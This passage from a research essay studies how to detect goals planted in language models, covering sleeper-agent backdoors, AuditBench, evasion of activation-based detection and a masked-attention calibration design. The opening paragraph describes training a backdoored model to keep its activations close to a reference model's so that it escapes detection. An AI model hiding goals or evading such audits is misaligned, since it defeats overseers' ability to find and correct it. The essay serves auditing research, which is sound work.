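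An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In the Harry Potter example, even the mildest version of this attack moved the most telling group from 1st place to 9th or 31st, depending on the prompts. But the backdoor then worked on fewer than half the prompts that should have triggered it. The researchers tried this attack on only one backdoor.

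The method would also miss a built-in goal that affects how the model handles ordinary prompts. The reference model would learn to reproduce the goal's effects, leaving no difference to detect.

### Whether any of these goals had to be stored

Finding these planted goals does not show that a test can find a goal stored in the KV cache. The table lists what each model could use instead of the cache.

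| Planted model | Notion of state in the test | Where the goal was | What the model could use instead of a stored goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Behaviour over inputs chosen by the agent | Weights | The weights and the conversation so far |
| Secret loyalty | Behaviour over inputs chosen by the auditor | Weights | The weights and the user's stated views |
| Amram's secret intentions | Probabilities of replies to chosen questions | System prompt | The system prompt |
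| *Spilling the Beans* | The model's answer to a direct question | Instructions in the context | The instructions |
| Sleeper agents | Activations at the last token of the prompt | Weights | The weights and the year in the prompt |
| Activation-matched backdoors | Difference from a reference model at the last token of the prompt | Weights | The weights and the trigger in the prompt |

Some of these behaviours take many turns to appear. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but each time it replies, it could judge from the text how long the conversation has been. The long tasks in *Spilling the Beans* also don't require storage, because the model can return to its instructions at any point.

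The sleeper agents come closest. Before writing any code, the model combines the year with the type of question, and a probe can read the result at the last token of the prompt. The model might store that result and use it while writing the code, or it might recompute it from the prompt at each token. The probe results fit both explanations, and the researchers did not edit the cache to test which is right.

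### A planted model that would test storage

To calibrate a test for stored goals, a tester needs pairs of models that behave identically but use different routes. She can adapt the second version of the running example, in which the first token states the goal, by putting several hundred x's and y's between that token and the query. Each letter is equally likely under either goal, so the letters contain no evidence about the goal, and knowing the goal doesn't help to predict them.

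Ordinary training would not settle the route, because the model could learn to look back at the first token when the query arrives. The tester can prevent this with an attention mask, like the one that stops a transformer from reading later tokens:

- In the storing model, the mask stops the query and the reply from reading the first token. The x's and y's can still read it, so the model can reply correctly only if it carries the goal forward in their cache entries.
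- In the re-deriving model, the mask stops the query and the reply from reading the x's and y's. The model can reply correctly only by going back to the first token.

The two models give the same probabilities after every transcript, so comparing their replies should not distinguish them. If a behavioural test tells them apart, training has left some other difference between them. The cache swap should separate them completely, because replacing the entries for the x's and y's should change only the storing model's reply.

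The re-deriving model is also a demanding control for probes. Information from the first token can reach its middle tokens and may leave a trace there, although nothing later can use that trace. A probe may be able to decode the goal from the trace, but reporting it as a stored goal would be a false positive. The tester could measure how often her procedure makes this mistake by training several hundred such models from different random starting weights. The models can be very small, so training them takes little compute.

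The set should include a model that replies "a" half the time whatever the first token is, and one that replies "a" 90% of the time in every context. Neither stores a goal, but a poorly designed test might wrongly detect one in the second model because of its built-in tendency to reply "a".

In this small example the goal is the same as the first token, so storing one is the same as storing the other. A larger version could use the purchasing model, with the delivery date and today's date in separate messages as before, followed by many unrelated turns. During training, a mask would keep the tokens of the final question and the recommendation from attending to either message. The tester would still have to show that the entries in between hold more than copies of the dates.

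A mask separates the routes more than they are likely to be separated in practice, since Li found that one model can use both. The calibration set therefore also needs models trained with both routes available, to check whether the test can detect when a model uses both.

### Do planted goals resemble goals that arise in training?

The main objection to all these results is that a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model intensively on one narrow subject. Anthropic noted that inserting the backdoor might have created the strong pattern its own probes detected. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that the models they trained themselves may be easier to examine than natural cases.

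Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to find the quirk with several tools that read activations. An investigator using one of these tools, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average.

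The researchers then trained new models on replies from the models that already had the quirks. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the success rate fell to 16.3%. It was also low, at 10.8%, when the researchers mixed examples of the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. Mixing them in is probably closer to how an unintended goal would arise. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were simple, but the results show that a detection rate from one method of planting may not apply to another.

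AuditBench shows the same problem in larger models. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes attempts to repeat the original sleeper-agent findings with Llama models. Further training removed the backdoor in some cases but not others, depending on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. Some effects were the opposite of those in the original study.

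But planted goals are not always easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities. In one published set of models, conversation scores fell to 85.7% of the original model's. When the researchers retrained these models more gently, those whose abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words. Damage from planting may therefore hide a behaviour from some tools. Training a model not to confess could also make a planted goal harder to find than a natural one that nobody has trained the model to conceal.

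There is little evidence from behaviours that the testers did not plant. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to two publicly released Chinese models to look for censorship of political topics. The ranking score for DeepSeek-7B was 0.22, compared with 0.16 for random rankings. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was stronger but varied with the measure of difference. This fits the view that natural behaviours are harder to detect. However, the comparison can't show whether the developers intended the censorship, and two models may handle sensitive questions differently for other reasons.

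The best reply to the objection is that calibration requires known answers, and there is usually no independent way to confirm a goal that arose by itself. Planted models also let a tester vary one thing at a time. She can plant the same goal by several methods, including training on another model's replies, and report the range of detection rates instead of the average. If a test works only on models trained in one way, it is probably detecting that kind of training. A test that works across all the methods deserves more confidence, but its measured sensitivity is still an estimate for planted goals and could be too high or too low for natural ones.

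The tester can measure the false-positive rate on ordinary models, so it depends less on how closely planted goals resemble natural ones. As in the comparison of logit matrices, she needs controls that have had harmless extra training, ideally on the subject of the suspected goal. For the purchasing model, one control could be a version trained on the same kinds of orders but with recommendations spread evenly among suppliers.
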